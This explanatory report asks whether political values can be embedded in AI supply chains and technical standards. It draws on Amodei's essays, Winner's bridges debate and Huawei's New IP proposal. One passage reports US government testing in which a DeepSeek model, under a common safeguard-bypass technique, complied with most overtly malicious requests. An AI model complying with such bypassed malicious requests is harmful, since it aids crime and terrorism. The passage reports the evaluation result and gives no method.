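# Can Political Values Be Embedded in AI Supply Chains and Technical Standards?

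## What does it mean to say that AI technology carries democratic or authoritarian values?

Governments and companies that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) often say that the technology carries political values. On this view, a country that buys chips, AI models or network equipment from a democracy also adopts some democratic practices, while one that buys from an authoritarian state acquires tools of censorship and surveillance. Many people extend this idea to technical standards, which are agreed written specifications for building, measuring or managing something. They hold that whoever drafts a standard can build a political preference into everyone else's equipment.

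A much-discussed recent version came from Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), dated 12 September. Amodei mainly argues that companies should slow the pace at which AI improves so that safety work can catch up. The plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as that proves possible, with authoritarian governments. Amodei treats competition with China as the limit on how far democracies can safely slow down. A Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", Amodei wrote in a passage reproduced in Bauschard (2026), *The Race to What?*. In Amodei's view, Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies avoid, and China could come to dominate democracies militarily,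 for instance with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, saw the dispute as being about a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, in which Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards. Amodei has kept to his position. In November, in *We Must Pace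 the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full stop to AI development, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

The danger in the September passage is military, and an AI-driven drone is dangerous whatever values its software favours. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is a better source for the claim about values. It argues that the political systems where the most advanced AI is developed will shape the rules and norms for its use. It adds that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI may remove that need. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter chip controls preserve the American lead and democracies set the norms. In the other, Chinese firms catch up, authoritarian regimes shape the norms, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible.

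The Western case predates today's models. Wright (2020) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* for the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that the US Congress funds to support democracy abroad. The paper focuses on affordances, the actions that a design makes easier or more likely for a given user in given circumstances. Household devices, cars and street lights that keep their data private by default are of little use to a secret police force. If every device has a permanent identifier that the government registers, the same equipment becomes much more useful to that force, even in a country whose laws currently forbid the abuse. Amodei worries about who holds the technology. Wright was also concerned with how engineers design it, since a democracy can hold technology whose design would make repression easier.

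### From the chip to city hall

An AI supply chain is everything a deployed AI system is built from or depends on: chips, data centres, training data, models, software and the firms that provide them. Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about parking permits, housing benefit and rubbish collection.

The calculations run on specialised chips, which do arithmetic quickly. The same chip can run the parking chatbot, a cancer-screening tool or a police face-matching system, and its arithmetic favours none of them. The supply of chips affects the speed and cost of the city's system, and whether the city can have it at all, since a government can forbid the sale. A maker could also add a function that reports a chip's location or shuts it down remotely. That would give the maker power over the city, but no influence on what the chatbot tells a tenant about housing benefit.

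Most cities rent time on such chips from a cloud company rather than owning them. Courts or security services in the countries where the company has its data centres or headquarters may be able to order it to hand over the city's records, and the company can close the city's account. Other parts of the supply chain determine how the chatbot words its answers.

The answers a city's chatbot gives come mostly from its model, the trained program that produces the text. The model's developer chose the training data and then trained it further to prefer some answers and refuse others. If a resident asks how to organise a march against the mayor, one model may explain how to notify the authorities while another changes the subject. In this sense, the product can literally contain a political preference. The city can still influence the answers by giving the model standing instructions. If the model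 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, the city can also train it further on its own examples. The model does not determine who may read the conversation afterwards.

To look up a resident's permit, the chatbot exchanges messages with the city's databases through a protocol, a standard for how machines communicate. Many AI systems use the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024. Small choices in a protocol can matter politically. If a protocol required every request to include the resident's identity number, any system that followed it would create a record of who asked what, whereas the city could leave an optional field empty. In either case, the protocol does not determine which databases the city connects.

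A software firm then builds the application that residents see. Its engineers choose whether people must log in, how long the system keeps conversations, and whether certain words alert an official. Finally, the city, as the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), decides what the chatbot is for and whether the police may search the records, within whatever limits the courts and the law impose.

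The deployer often has the final say, but it starts from other people's defaults, and changing them takes money and skill that a small city may lack. Lock-in, where switching costs keep a design in use after the reasons for it have gone, can leave a deployer formally free to change a system but with little practical ability to do so. A system's nationality also becomes less clear as layers from different countries are combined. A German city could run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in a Frankfurt data centre, with its records under German law. Asking which country's values "the system" carries would then make little sense without specifying which part is meant.

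### Who writes the standards

Standards let parts from different makers work together. Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, notes that without them industries would fragment and buyers would face higher prices and depend more on single vendors. Four standards bodies matter most in the disputes over AI and the networks that carry it, and they differ considerably in whom they admit and how they resolve disagreements.

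| Body | What it covers | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU (International Telecommunication Union) | Telecoms and related services, as the UN's agency for the field | Governments; companies and universities can join as paying members | By consensus where possible; governments have the final say on texts that affect policy or regulation |
| ISO and IEC (International Organization for Standardization; International Electrotechnical Commission) | Almost every industry; a joint committee handles AI | One national standards organisation per country, which sends experts | National votes: a draft needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
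| 3GPP (3rd Generation Partnership Project) | Mobile networks, including 5G | Companies and other organisations that belong to one of seven national or regional standards bodies | By consensus; if that fails, by 71% of the votes cast |
| IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) | The internet's protocols | Any individual; there is no formal membership | By "rough consensus", which the chair of the working group judges |

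The last of these rules is the strangest to an outsider. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus*, traces it to a 1992 saying by the internet engineer Dave Clark, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." A chair asks whether the group has dealt with every serious technical objection, not how many people are on each side. Resnick argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, which makes sense if the hundred have joined only to add numbers and bring no new argument. The engineer Mark Nottingham adds the practical reason that, without a membership list, nobody could say who has a right to vote.

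Under these rules, influence comes from different sources. Governments have seats at the ITU, where diplomacy can win support from states that send few engineers. In 3GPP, companies gain influence by sending many skilled people with detailed proposals, as Clingendael says Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, did for 5G. The Chinese state also coordinates its national position through committees that mirror the international ones, while European positions form more slowly from the bottom up. At the IETF, governments have no national vote, though officials can take part like anyone else, and large firms can pay more engineers to attend.

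### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard has no legal force of its own, and it gains some most directly through legislation. The European Union, for example, passes laws that set broad requirements, then asks European standards bodies to work out the technical details. Once the EU officially cites the result, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a firm that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the law. A firm may comply another way, but it then has to prove compliance by its own means, which most would rather avoid.

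Public purchasing can push suppliers to follow standards without legally requiring them to. Nottingham points to a circular from the White House budget office that encourages US agencies to prefer products built to standards developed by consensus. A supplier that ignores those standards may lose a very large customer.

Market dominance can make a standard binding in practice without any official act. A phone maker can ignore 3GPP's specifications, but its phones won't connect to other companies' networks.

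How voluntary a standard is therefore depends on which country is adopting it. Wright argued that authoritarian states cannot force standards on a power like the United States, but that poorer countries often adopt ITU, ISO and IEC standards because they lack the resources to write their own. Many of these countries, in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, had also accepted infrastructure under China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas construction and lending, and several of the agreements contained clauses on standards. If standards do spread political values, the effect is most likely to appear in these countries. Wright also warned against overstating China's influence, which in 2020 was growing but far from dominant in ISO or IEC.

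### What counts as democratic or authoritarian

AI technology can usefully be said to carry democratic values if its design limits a state's ability to watch, identify, silence or punish people without an independent check, and authoritarian values if its design extends that ability. Broader uses of "democratic values", which range from free elections to politeness online, are too broad to test. Under the narrower definition, a city chatbot limits the state's ability if it deletes conversations after a day, and extends it if it stores them under each resident's name and lets the police read them without a warrant.

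The words "without independent check" are important because monitoring is not unique to any type of regime. Wright gives the example of nineteenth-century Britain, which greatly expanded its inspections of factories, food and disease while its parliamentary system became steadily more democratic. Democracies can also build unchecked surveillance, and authoritarian states can build harmless technology, such as a parking system.

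The political argument includes some things that fall outside the narrow sense. Anthropic's May paper supports its case for an American lead partly with safety results. When US government testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. This difference is relevant to crime and terrorism, but it does not show whether the model helps a state control its citizens.

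Several critics reject the two-way division. The American magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's picture of democracies battling autocracies "Manichean", meaning pure good against pure evil. The same article, as quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that what matters to its neighbours is whether it is aggressive. That is a fair reply to the military argument, but it is weaker against a claim about exported surveillance tools, which concerns how the importing governments treat their own people.

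Others think the values overlap. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who advises the British government, told China's state news agency, Xinhua, that societies under different systems of government share "a common set of values about what we think is desirable" (Shao, 2026, *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*). Shadbolt is probably right at that level of generality, but people who agree that AI should not cheat or lie can still disagree about police access to records. Authoritarian governments object that their societies should not have to accept Western values embedded in AI systems, according to the Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia*. Governments that make this objection accept that AI can embed values and dispute only whose values it should embed.

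Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, instead distinguished between AI that a few companies control and AI that everyone can get cheaply. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu did not trust Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the second kind. Yet while describing a more hopeful future, Liu broke off for fear that the post would not get past the censors. Concentrated corporate power may be the bigger problem, as Liu believes, but a state's power to silence people, which constrained Liu's own post, is a separate one.

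### Three claims in one

When politicians or executives say that a supplier spreads its values, they may mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The design claim is that a product has an embedded value, meaning one that it favours because of how engineers designed it, and not only because of who uses it.

The leverage claim is about the power to withhold, alter or monitor a supply. It can hold even if the product carries no values. An American chip is no more democratic than a Chinese one, but a government that controls chip sales can slow a rival down. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described this concern with leverage, telling the Associated Press that China and the United States each want to make sure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

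The commercial claim is that the supplier gains money and prestige. Critics of Amodei on both sides of the Pacific make this claim. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang attributed Amodei's proposals to commercial interest. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A commercial motive is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

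A single technical standard can be used to support all three claims. In June 2019 the ITU adopted a standard for "smart" street lights that the Chinese firms ZTE and China Mobile had proposed. It includes an option to add video monitoring, which can be used to support the design claim. According to Wright, the requirements also reportedly match the design of ZTE's own street light, which gives the company a commercial edge over rivals. A city that bought the whole system might also come to depend on ZTE for repairs and updates, and that dependence would be a source of leverage.

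The design claim is the hardest of the three to establish. Philosophers still dispute whether an object can hold a value, and in practice anyone making the claim would have to show that a feature favours a political outcome, that deployers do not switch it off, that removing it is costly, and that outcomes differ where the design differs but users and laws are the same. By Wright's description, the street-light standard meets at most the first of these conditions, because a city can buy the lights without the cameras.

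## Can a technical object hold a political value at all?

The modern argument about politics in objects usually starts with the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner argued that the politics of machines and buildings do not come entirely from the people who use them. The legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman later echoed the title in an essay on AI standards.

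Winner described two kinds of case. In one, people settle a political question by building something that gives one side what it wanted, without needing a law or a vote. Some people do this on purpose, but Winner thought the more important examples involved no plot, because "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance" in favour of certain interests. For example, researchers at the University of California developed the mechanical tomato harvester to make picking cheaper. It suited only large farms, so many smaller growers left the business, though nobody had to intend them harm.

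The other kind covers technologies that seem to require a particular form of authority. The main example is nuclear power. A reactor needs a disciplined chain of command, and its plutonium needs guards. Winner worried that fear of theft would push governments to loosen the courts' checks on the police. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, took this to mean that a country cannot choose nuclear plants and keep its democratic forms. That strong claim looks wrong, since France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and still holds free elections. But Winner also allowed for weaker versions, in which a technology is strongly compatible with a political arrangement without requiring it, or the arrangement applies only inside the plant. Few people would want a reactor crew to decide by majority vote, but a country can run its reactors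 by command without changing how it elects its parliament.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI could let authoritarian rulers do without human enforcers, which would make the technology compatible with authoritarian rule. Automated policing would suit a ruler who cannot trust the police, but its existence would not force any government to use it.

### The bridges to Jones Beach

Winner relied mainly on one story to illustrate deliberate political design, and it became the most famous example in the field. By 1998 Joerges could find 151 journal citations of the essay or its reprint, and Winner told him that almost every technology book on his own shelves quoted it.

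The story concerns Robert Moses, who controlled much of the park and road building around New York from the 1920s onwards. In Winner's telling, Moses ordered some two hundred overpasses on Long Island to be built too low for buses to pass under. The parkways beneath them led towards Jones Beach, a public beach Moses had created. New Yorkers with cars could take these roads to the beach, but those who depended on buses, who were more often poor or Black, could not.

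Winner took this from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Caro had it from two people. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer and close aide, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed how low one of the bridges was and measured the next one at eleven feet by the kerb, when he had expected fourteen. Caro also described how Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and how the state parks required permits for buses, which Black groups found very hard to get.

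In a later interview, excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), Caro says Shapiro told him that Moses's side had already obtained a law that kept buses off the parkways, and that the low bridges were a precaution in case someone repealed it. "It's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up," Shapiro said.

Joerges found the story weak at nearly every step. The evidence of intent consisted of two conversations held decades after the event, and he knew of no earlier source. People could also reach the sea without the parkways. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. American civil engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost a great deal and that commercial traffic could not use parkways anyway.

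The engineers' last point is the strongest objection. Parkways began as long, thin parks for pleasure driving, and park authorities across the United States kept trucks and buses off them. Joerges found one exception, the road from Washington to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long dispute. He concluded that Moses could hardly have admitted buses on Long Island even if he had wanted to.

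Joerges called Moses an undemocratic scoundrel and a "structural racist", like practically everyone in the East Coast establishment. But he noted that few poor Black New Yorkers seemed to go to Jones Beach even after many more of them had cars, which points to causes other than the bridges. He admitted that he was relying on his correspondents' impressions. Moses himself had named one of these other causes in 1951, when he told the mayor that an 80-cent fare was driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island.

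The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same volume of the journal. They presented a bus timetable for Jones Beach, which appears to refute the claim that buses couldn't get there, but they declined to draw that conclusion. They argued that nobody could ever establish Moses's true intentions, and that the story was a kind of urban legend that would keep spreading whether or not anyone debunked it. The timetable is weaker evidence than it seems, because Caro had said that buses could reach the beach by local roads, and complained that the trip was long and arduous.

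Joerges answered them in *Scams cannot be busted* (1999). He said that they had misread him. Moses's intentions played no significant part in his argument, his own version was open to challenge too, and his target was Winner's general claim about technical objects. He also rejected the label "urban legend", because an urban legend has no known author and almost never a document behind it, whereas this story has an author and a source. He preferred to call it a parable, a neat tale that makes a theory vivid for students, and he expected scholars to cite it less often in future. The story has remained popular outside universities. Pete Buttigieg, then US transportation secretary, repeated it while promoting a billion-dollar fund for neighbourhoods that highways had cut apart, and History News Network described it as a disputed anecdote.

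Thomas Campanella of Cornell University measured the bridges in 2017. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his results for the Southern State Parkway, which Moses planned in 1925 as a route to Jones Beach. Eastbound clearances averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four bridges were lower than eight feet. He found these clearances substantially lower than those on the older parkways in Westchester County, north of the city, which had served as the model. Koppelman's figure of eleven feet is about two feet more than Campanella's average, so the two men probably measured different bridges, or different points under them.

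These figures count against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing on Long Island that other parks commissioners did not do. They fit Shapiro's account, although a wish to save money could also produce low bridges. But Campanella agreed with Joerges about the law. All the early American parkways excluded commercial traffic, including buses, and he thought the reason was the look of the road and had nothing to do with race. NYC Urbanism still concluded that Moses probably lowered the bridges to keep people out, which is plausible on the present evidence. It is much harder to show that the bridges kept anyone out, because the law already barred buses.

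### Is the value in the object, the designer or the user?

Some philosophers think the historical dispute hardly matters. Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that defenders of neutrality usually claim that technical objects *cannot* embody moral values. One imaginary counterexample would refute that claim, so Winner's bridges could serve as one even if Moses had never built them. The logic is right, but a minister who says that a particular country's equipment actually carries its values needs a real case.

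The fullest defence of neutrality comes from the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 paper took its title from the slogan that guns don't kill, people kill. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in two premises. The first is that if an object contains a value in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify that value from the object. The second is that nobody can do this. The conclusion is that objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

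Pitt used the overpass to defend the second premise. Its blueprint includes a number for its height, but that is one number among many, and he saw no principled way to tell which of them was a human value. In the finished bridge he found bricks and pavement, and he asked where the values were: "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He also asked *whose* values an object would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, his university, stands for prestige to the president and for a possible professional career to the players.

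The answer depends largely on how one defines a value. Pitt defines it as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, one that motivates action. Bridges don't endorse anything, so his conclusion that they can't hold values follows almost immediately. Miller objects that this definition begs the question and instead defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels adds a simpler correction, that a value such as fairness is what people endorse, not the act of endorsing it.

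Miller then attacks both premises. He argues against the first that some designs work because people don't notice the value in them. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by give the bars no thought. An open ban might have met with protest. He answers the second premise with a rule for finding values. If a function is value-laden, an object needs certain physical features to perform it well, and those features have no other reasonable justification, then the object embodies the value.

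The last condition is strict, and the parkway bridges probably fail it. Miller assumes, for the sake of argument, that Winner's history is correct. If it isn't, the lower cost of building low bridges is a reasonable justification, whether or not it was Moses's own. Most surveillance features have a justification too. A camera on a street light can help manage traffic, and a phone company keeps call records for billing. A rule that exempts every feature with a reasonable justification will miss many of the cases that worry people.

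Heyndels reaches the same conclusion as Miller by a different argument. He thinks Pitt is wrong to describe a bridge in purely physical terms, as bricks and pavement. People make bridges for a purpose, so a proper description of one has to mention its function. Biologists and social scientists already identify functions by observation, and Heyndels sees nothing mysterious in doing the same for artefacts. He argues that once we know an artefact's function, we also know the value that goes with it, and he includes harmful functions that nobody intended. Pitt could still reply that functions are facts about what people want from a thing, so the value belongs to the people.

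Hardly anyone now defends the crude form of neutrality, the view that technology makes no moral difference. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Fabio Tollon (2021) discusses an example from the philosophers Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, in which a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nobody does. The bomb plainly affects the moral judgement of the act. Peterson and Spahn accept this and defend only weak neutrality, the view that an object can change the consequences of an act without having any value of its own. A government choosing between suppliers could accept weak neutrality and still care a great deal about what it buys.

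The Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes give designers the central role. They hold that an object embodies a value when someone designed it for that value and its designed properties can contribute to it. A sea dike meets both conditions, because engineers build dikes for safety and a sound dike keeps the water out. An ordinary kitchen knife does not, because its function is to cut, and cutting can serve someone's health or a murder. Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish the value that designers intended, the value that the object embodies and the value that it realises in practice. A good dike on a coast that never floods embodies safety but does not realise it in practice.

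The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose argument Tollon sets out and largely accepts, thinks that intentions are the wrong basis for an object's value. They are hard to discover, as the long argument over Moses shows. Two engineers could also make physically identical devices for different purposes, and nobody could then say whose intentions settle the value. And if the original purpose fixes an object's value for good, the object cannot acquire a new value when people put it to a new use. Technical standards make intentions even harder to identify, because delegates from dozens of companies may agree on a text for different reasons, and there may be no single intention to find.

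Klenk's alternative starts from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer a person or an animal. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to a cat. For Klenk, an object embodies a value if it enables actions that people have reason to favour or oppose, whatever its designer intended. Affordances depend partly on the user, but Klenk argues that they are still objective properties of the thing. Tollon's example is a glass of water, which affords drinking even when nobody is thirsty.

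The trouble with this account is that almost any object affords almost any use. A spoon can be used to kill someone, and a plain notebook can be used to keep secret-police files. Tollon responds by grading affordances by their force, from those that merely invite an action to those that press for it. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but the AK-47 does so with more force. Tollon's best evidence concerns defaults. When workplace pensions in the UK changed from opt-in to opt-out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points, although everyone remained free to leave. Researchers can measure this kind of force, but only by observing what people do.

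The French sociologist Bruno Latour doubted that objects hold power on their own. In Joerges's summary, "the power of things does not lie in themselves" but in their connections to other things. Latour's example was an automatic door closer, which makes a door awkward for small children, frail old people and anyone carrying boxes. In practice the people carrying boxes are often furniture removers, but a millionaire with his arms full would have the same trouble. Moses's bridges, likewise, would stop a luxury coach as surely as a city bus.

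Latour's point explains much about Long Island. If the bridges kept people from the beach, they did so in combination with the ban on buses, the missing railway branch, the fares and permits, and many poorer families' lack of a car. A change in any of these would have changed the effect of the same bridges. By the 1920s some working-class buyers could afford a cheap second-hand car and drive under them.

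Joerges takes this further, arguing that the power of built things comes from rules about who may legitimately use them, never from their form. That goes too far. A bus that is too tall will hit a low bridge regardless of the rules or what anyone thinks the bridge means, as a bus full of high-school students did on the Southern State Parkway.

### Four tests for an embedded value

No position in this debate clearly beats the others, but most contain something worth keeping in a practical test. The four working tests below draw on the debate, but they are this report's own, and none of the philosophers proposed them as a set. In the rest of this report, a technology counts as having an embedded political value only if it passes all four.

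1. A design feature favours a political outcome. This follows Klenk and Tollon in asking what the design makes easier, and for whom. The designer's motives are not part of the test, although they can be a good clue about where to look. Someone also has to name the feature. "The supplier is Chinese" and "the supplier is American" are facts about a company and not about a design.

2. Deployers do not simply switch it off. Van de Poel and Kroes separated the value that an object embodies from the value that it realises, and an optional feature may never realise anything. A default that most deployers leave alone passes, as the pension default would. A setting that hardly anyone turns on does not.

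3. It is costly to remove or replace. Shapiro's remark about tearing down a bridge is the reason for this test. Miller makes the more general point that values in objects matter because objects outlast the people who built them. The cost may be money or expertise, or it may be the loss of a connection to everyone else's equipment.

4. Outcomes differ when the design differs and the users and laws stay the same. Woolgar complained, in an earlier paper, that stories like Winner's treat an outcome as the plain effect of a technology when other causes could explain it. Latour's argument about connections gives the same reason for caution. The remedy is a comparison that holds the surroundings still.

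The fourth test is the hardest to meet, because two countries with the same laws, similar users and different technology are hard to find. The third test also needs care, because a design may be expensive to replace only because of lock-in, which can keep even a neutral design in place. A technology that fails these tests can still be dangerous, because its supplier may have leverage over its customers.

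The bridges are a good case to try the reasoning on first. The political outcome here is who could get to a public beach, but the same reasoning applies to a state's power to watch or punish its critics.

The bridges pass the first test. A clearance of under nine feet lets cars through and stops buses, which in New York at the time sorted people by income and, to a large extent, by race. The second test hardly applies, because a bridge can't be switched off. The bridges also pass the third test. Caro put their number at 170 or 180, and replacing them all would be very expensive. Trucks and buses still occasionally hit the low ones.

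The bridges fail the fourth test. The closest to a fair comparison is the Westchester parkways, where the bridges were higher but the authorities also excluded buses. As long as the bans lasted, the height of a bridge made no difference to who could ride along the road beneath it. Height would have mattered if New York had lifted its ban, as bus companies persuaded the authorities to do on the road to Mount Vernon, because the low bridges would still have kept buses off Moses's parkways.

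According to Shapiro, that was why they were built low. Wright's warning about devices with permanent identifiers is similar. The fourth test is least useful for features of this kind, because they make no difference to outcomes until the legal protection is gone, and by then they may be very hard to remove.

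## Were China's proposals at the UN telecoms agency a way to export censorship?

In September 2019 Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP). IP gives every connected machine an address and lets network equipment pass data towards that address, so almost everything online depends on it. Two state-owned operators, China Mobile and China Unicom, backed the plan, along with CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. Within months, critics were describing New IP as a way to build Chinese censorship into the internet itself.

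### How New IP came and went

Huawei argued that today's internet could not support the services of 2030, such as holographic calls, remote surgery and networks of vehicles. The Internet Protocol (IP) does not guarantee when data will arrive, which hardly matters for an email but matters a great deal to a surgeon operating a robot from another city.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet and is the IETF's legal home, lists the features that Huawei advertised. Addresses could vary in length and identify objects as well as places on the network. Users' devices could attach instructions telling the network how to handle their data. The network would guarantee delivery times, and many separate networks could connect while each ran its own protocols.

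New IP became famous for a shut-off command, which the Financial Times reported in March 2020 would let a central part of the network cut off a given address. The Internet Society's list of the design's features doesn't mention such a command, though the list is only a summary. The idea did not originate in China. In 2008 David Andersen of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues proposed a shut-off message in a design called the Accountable Internet Protocol. It would let a machine under a flood of junk traffic tell the sender's hardware to stop. If a state operator could give that order instead of the victim, the same mechanism could silence anyone.

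The ITU had asked the IETF for comments, and the engineers who maintain IP replied on 30 March 2020 in the IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020). ("LS" is short for liaison statement, a formal letter between standards bodies.) They wrote that Huawei had misdescribed the existing internet. Huawei claimed that it suited only telephones and computers, but billions of sensors and other devices were already using it. Huawei presented satellite links as a new challenge, but the IETF had published a document on them in 1999. They added that no protocol could offer near-instant response worldwide, because light covers only about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second.

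The engineers worried most about fragmentation. Networks that use different kinds of addresses need translators between them, which make connections slower and more fragile, and Huawei had complained about such translators. The engineers concluded that replacing IP from the top down would create "network islands". They did not mention censorship in the letter. They did defend the IETF's control over IP. The IETF holds the copyright and change control, and they asked the ITU not to accept proposals to alter IP until the IETF had discussed them. They promised to treat the ITU's technologies the same way.

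Europe's telecoms operators also objected, through their association ETNO, largely because a new protocol might force them to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. They also wanted the ITU to keep out of work that the IETF was already doing.

In July 2020 Huawei renamed New IP "Future Vertical Communication Networks" without changing its substance. That December, the two ITU study groups (committees of experts) handling it declined to take it up and agreed not to discuss it again until at least March 2022. According to the Internet Society, pieces of it came back within months. In March 2021 one study group received proposals on "polymorphic networking" and on immersive real-time communication, and in September another received one on security for 5G services with guaranteed timing. Some of these proposals are only loosely connected to New IP. The IETF and 3GPP were already working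 on guaranteed timing, so a proposal about it did not necessarily come from New IP.

### What a censor could do with the packet header

Data crosses the internet in small bundles called packets, which routers pass from one network to the next. Each packet starts with a header, which works like the writing on an envelope. In today's IP, the header gives the sender's and recipient's addresses and little else that would interest a censor.

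*SoK* (Wrana, Barradas and Asokan, 2024), a survey of redesigned internets by computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, describes a New IP header with three parts. The shipping part holds the addresses. The contract part holds instructions, each made up of an event, a condition and an action from a fixed list that every router knows. The payload part can describe what the packet contains. A hospital might use a contract to say that a packet for a surgical robot is worthless after ten milliseconds, so that routers either prioritize it or discard it.

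Suppose a government controls the routers inside its borders. Wrana and colleagues assume that it cannot break encryption and has not planted spyware on anybody's phone. Its routers can still read every contract, because the header has to be unencrypted for routers to follow its instructions. The government would learn what sort of service each packet was meant to get, even when the contents were secret.

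Its routers could also write in the header, since New IP does not protect it from changes. If a connection looked suspicious, a router could add PktTrace, an instruction for every later router to report the packet's route and the time it spent there. The packet would carry that instruction across the border, and foreign routers that followed the protocol would send their reports back. If the packet had gone to a forbidden site, the government could block the rest of the connection. On today's internet, a censor's routers see very little of a packet once it has left the country.

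Another instruction, BoundedLatency, sets a deadline after which routers discard the packet. Tools such as Tor hide who is talking to whom by relaying traffic through several volunteers' computers, and each relay adds delay. A government could block these connections without having to recognise them by adding a deadline that ordinary browsing would usually meet but relayed traffic would miss.

Tracing a packet abroad would require foreign operators to run New IP and obey instructions that someone else had put in the packet, which they might never do. Wrana and colleagues also note that how much PktTrace reveals would depend on how engineers implemented it. They reasoned from published designs, and nobody has observed the effects they predict in a running network.

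Censors already have many methods that don't depend on New IP. They block addresses, scan packets for forbidden patterns, and inject fake messages that make a user's computer drop a connection. They also forge answers from the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns website names into addresses. They can often guess which website someone is visiting from the size and timing of encrypted packets. New IP would not change the DNS, so forged answers would work as well as before, and it offers no way to read encrypted contents. A government that wants to disconnect a town can already order its operators to do it, so the reported shut-off command is less new than it sounds.

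### Five other redesigned internets

Wrana and colleagues compared New IP with five other designs. Four came out of an American programme in which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, paid universities to rethink the internet. The fifth, SCION, also came from university research, and Swiss banks and hospitals are exploring it as protection against cyberattacks.

| Design | Backers | What would help a censor | What would hinder a censor |
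|---|---|---|---|
| Named Data Networking | NSF | Each request names the content that the user wants, and copies stored in routers can reveal who asked for it | Requests don't identify the sender's or recipient's machine |
| MobilityFirst | NSF | Routers can change a packet's destination on the way | Addresses that change mid-route defeat simple blocking |
| NEBULA | NSF | Packets carry proof of which providers approved the route, so a censor can refuse those it dislikes | Cryptographic checks stop routers from altering the route |
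| XIA | NSF | Packets can show their whole route, and routers can divert them | Users can encrypt part of the address |
| SCION | Universities; Swiss finance and healthcare | A state can force traffic through one checkpoint | Cryptographic checks protect the route, and public route lists can help users reach relays that evade censorship |
| New IP | Huawei and Chinese state operators | Routers can read instructions and add their own | Processing delays may make encrypted traffic harder to recognise |

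The American designs could help censors in several ways. With Named Data Networking, a user requests a university's video by name, without first connecting to the university's website, and every router on the way can read that name. The design also requires publishers to sign their data to prevent forgeries, so a censor could block everything that carried the university's signature, whatever name it circulated under. Routers keep copies of popular material to save time, and a government that controlled a router could search those copies for banned items and link them to the people who had requested them.

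SCION groups networks into "trust domains", which can follow legal or national borders, and a few core networks manage the routes for each domain. Whoever controlled the core could send all traffic through a single point and use cryptography to enforce the route. China's present system has no such point. Internet providers there receive censorship guidelines and apply them unevenly, so a way around the censorship may work in one place and fail in another. In this respect, SCION would be at least as useful to a censor as New IP.

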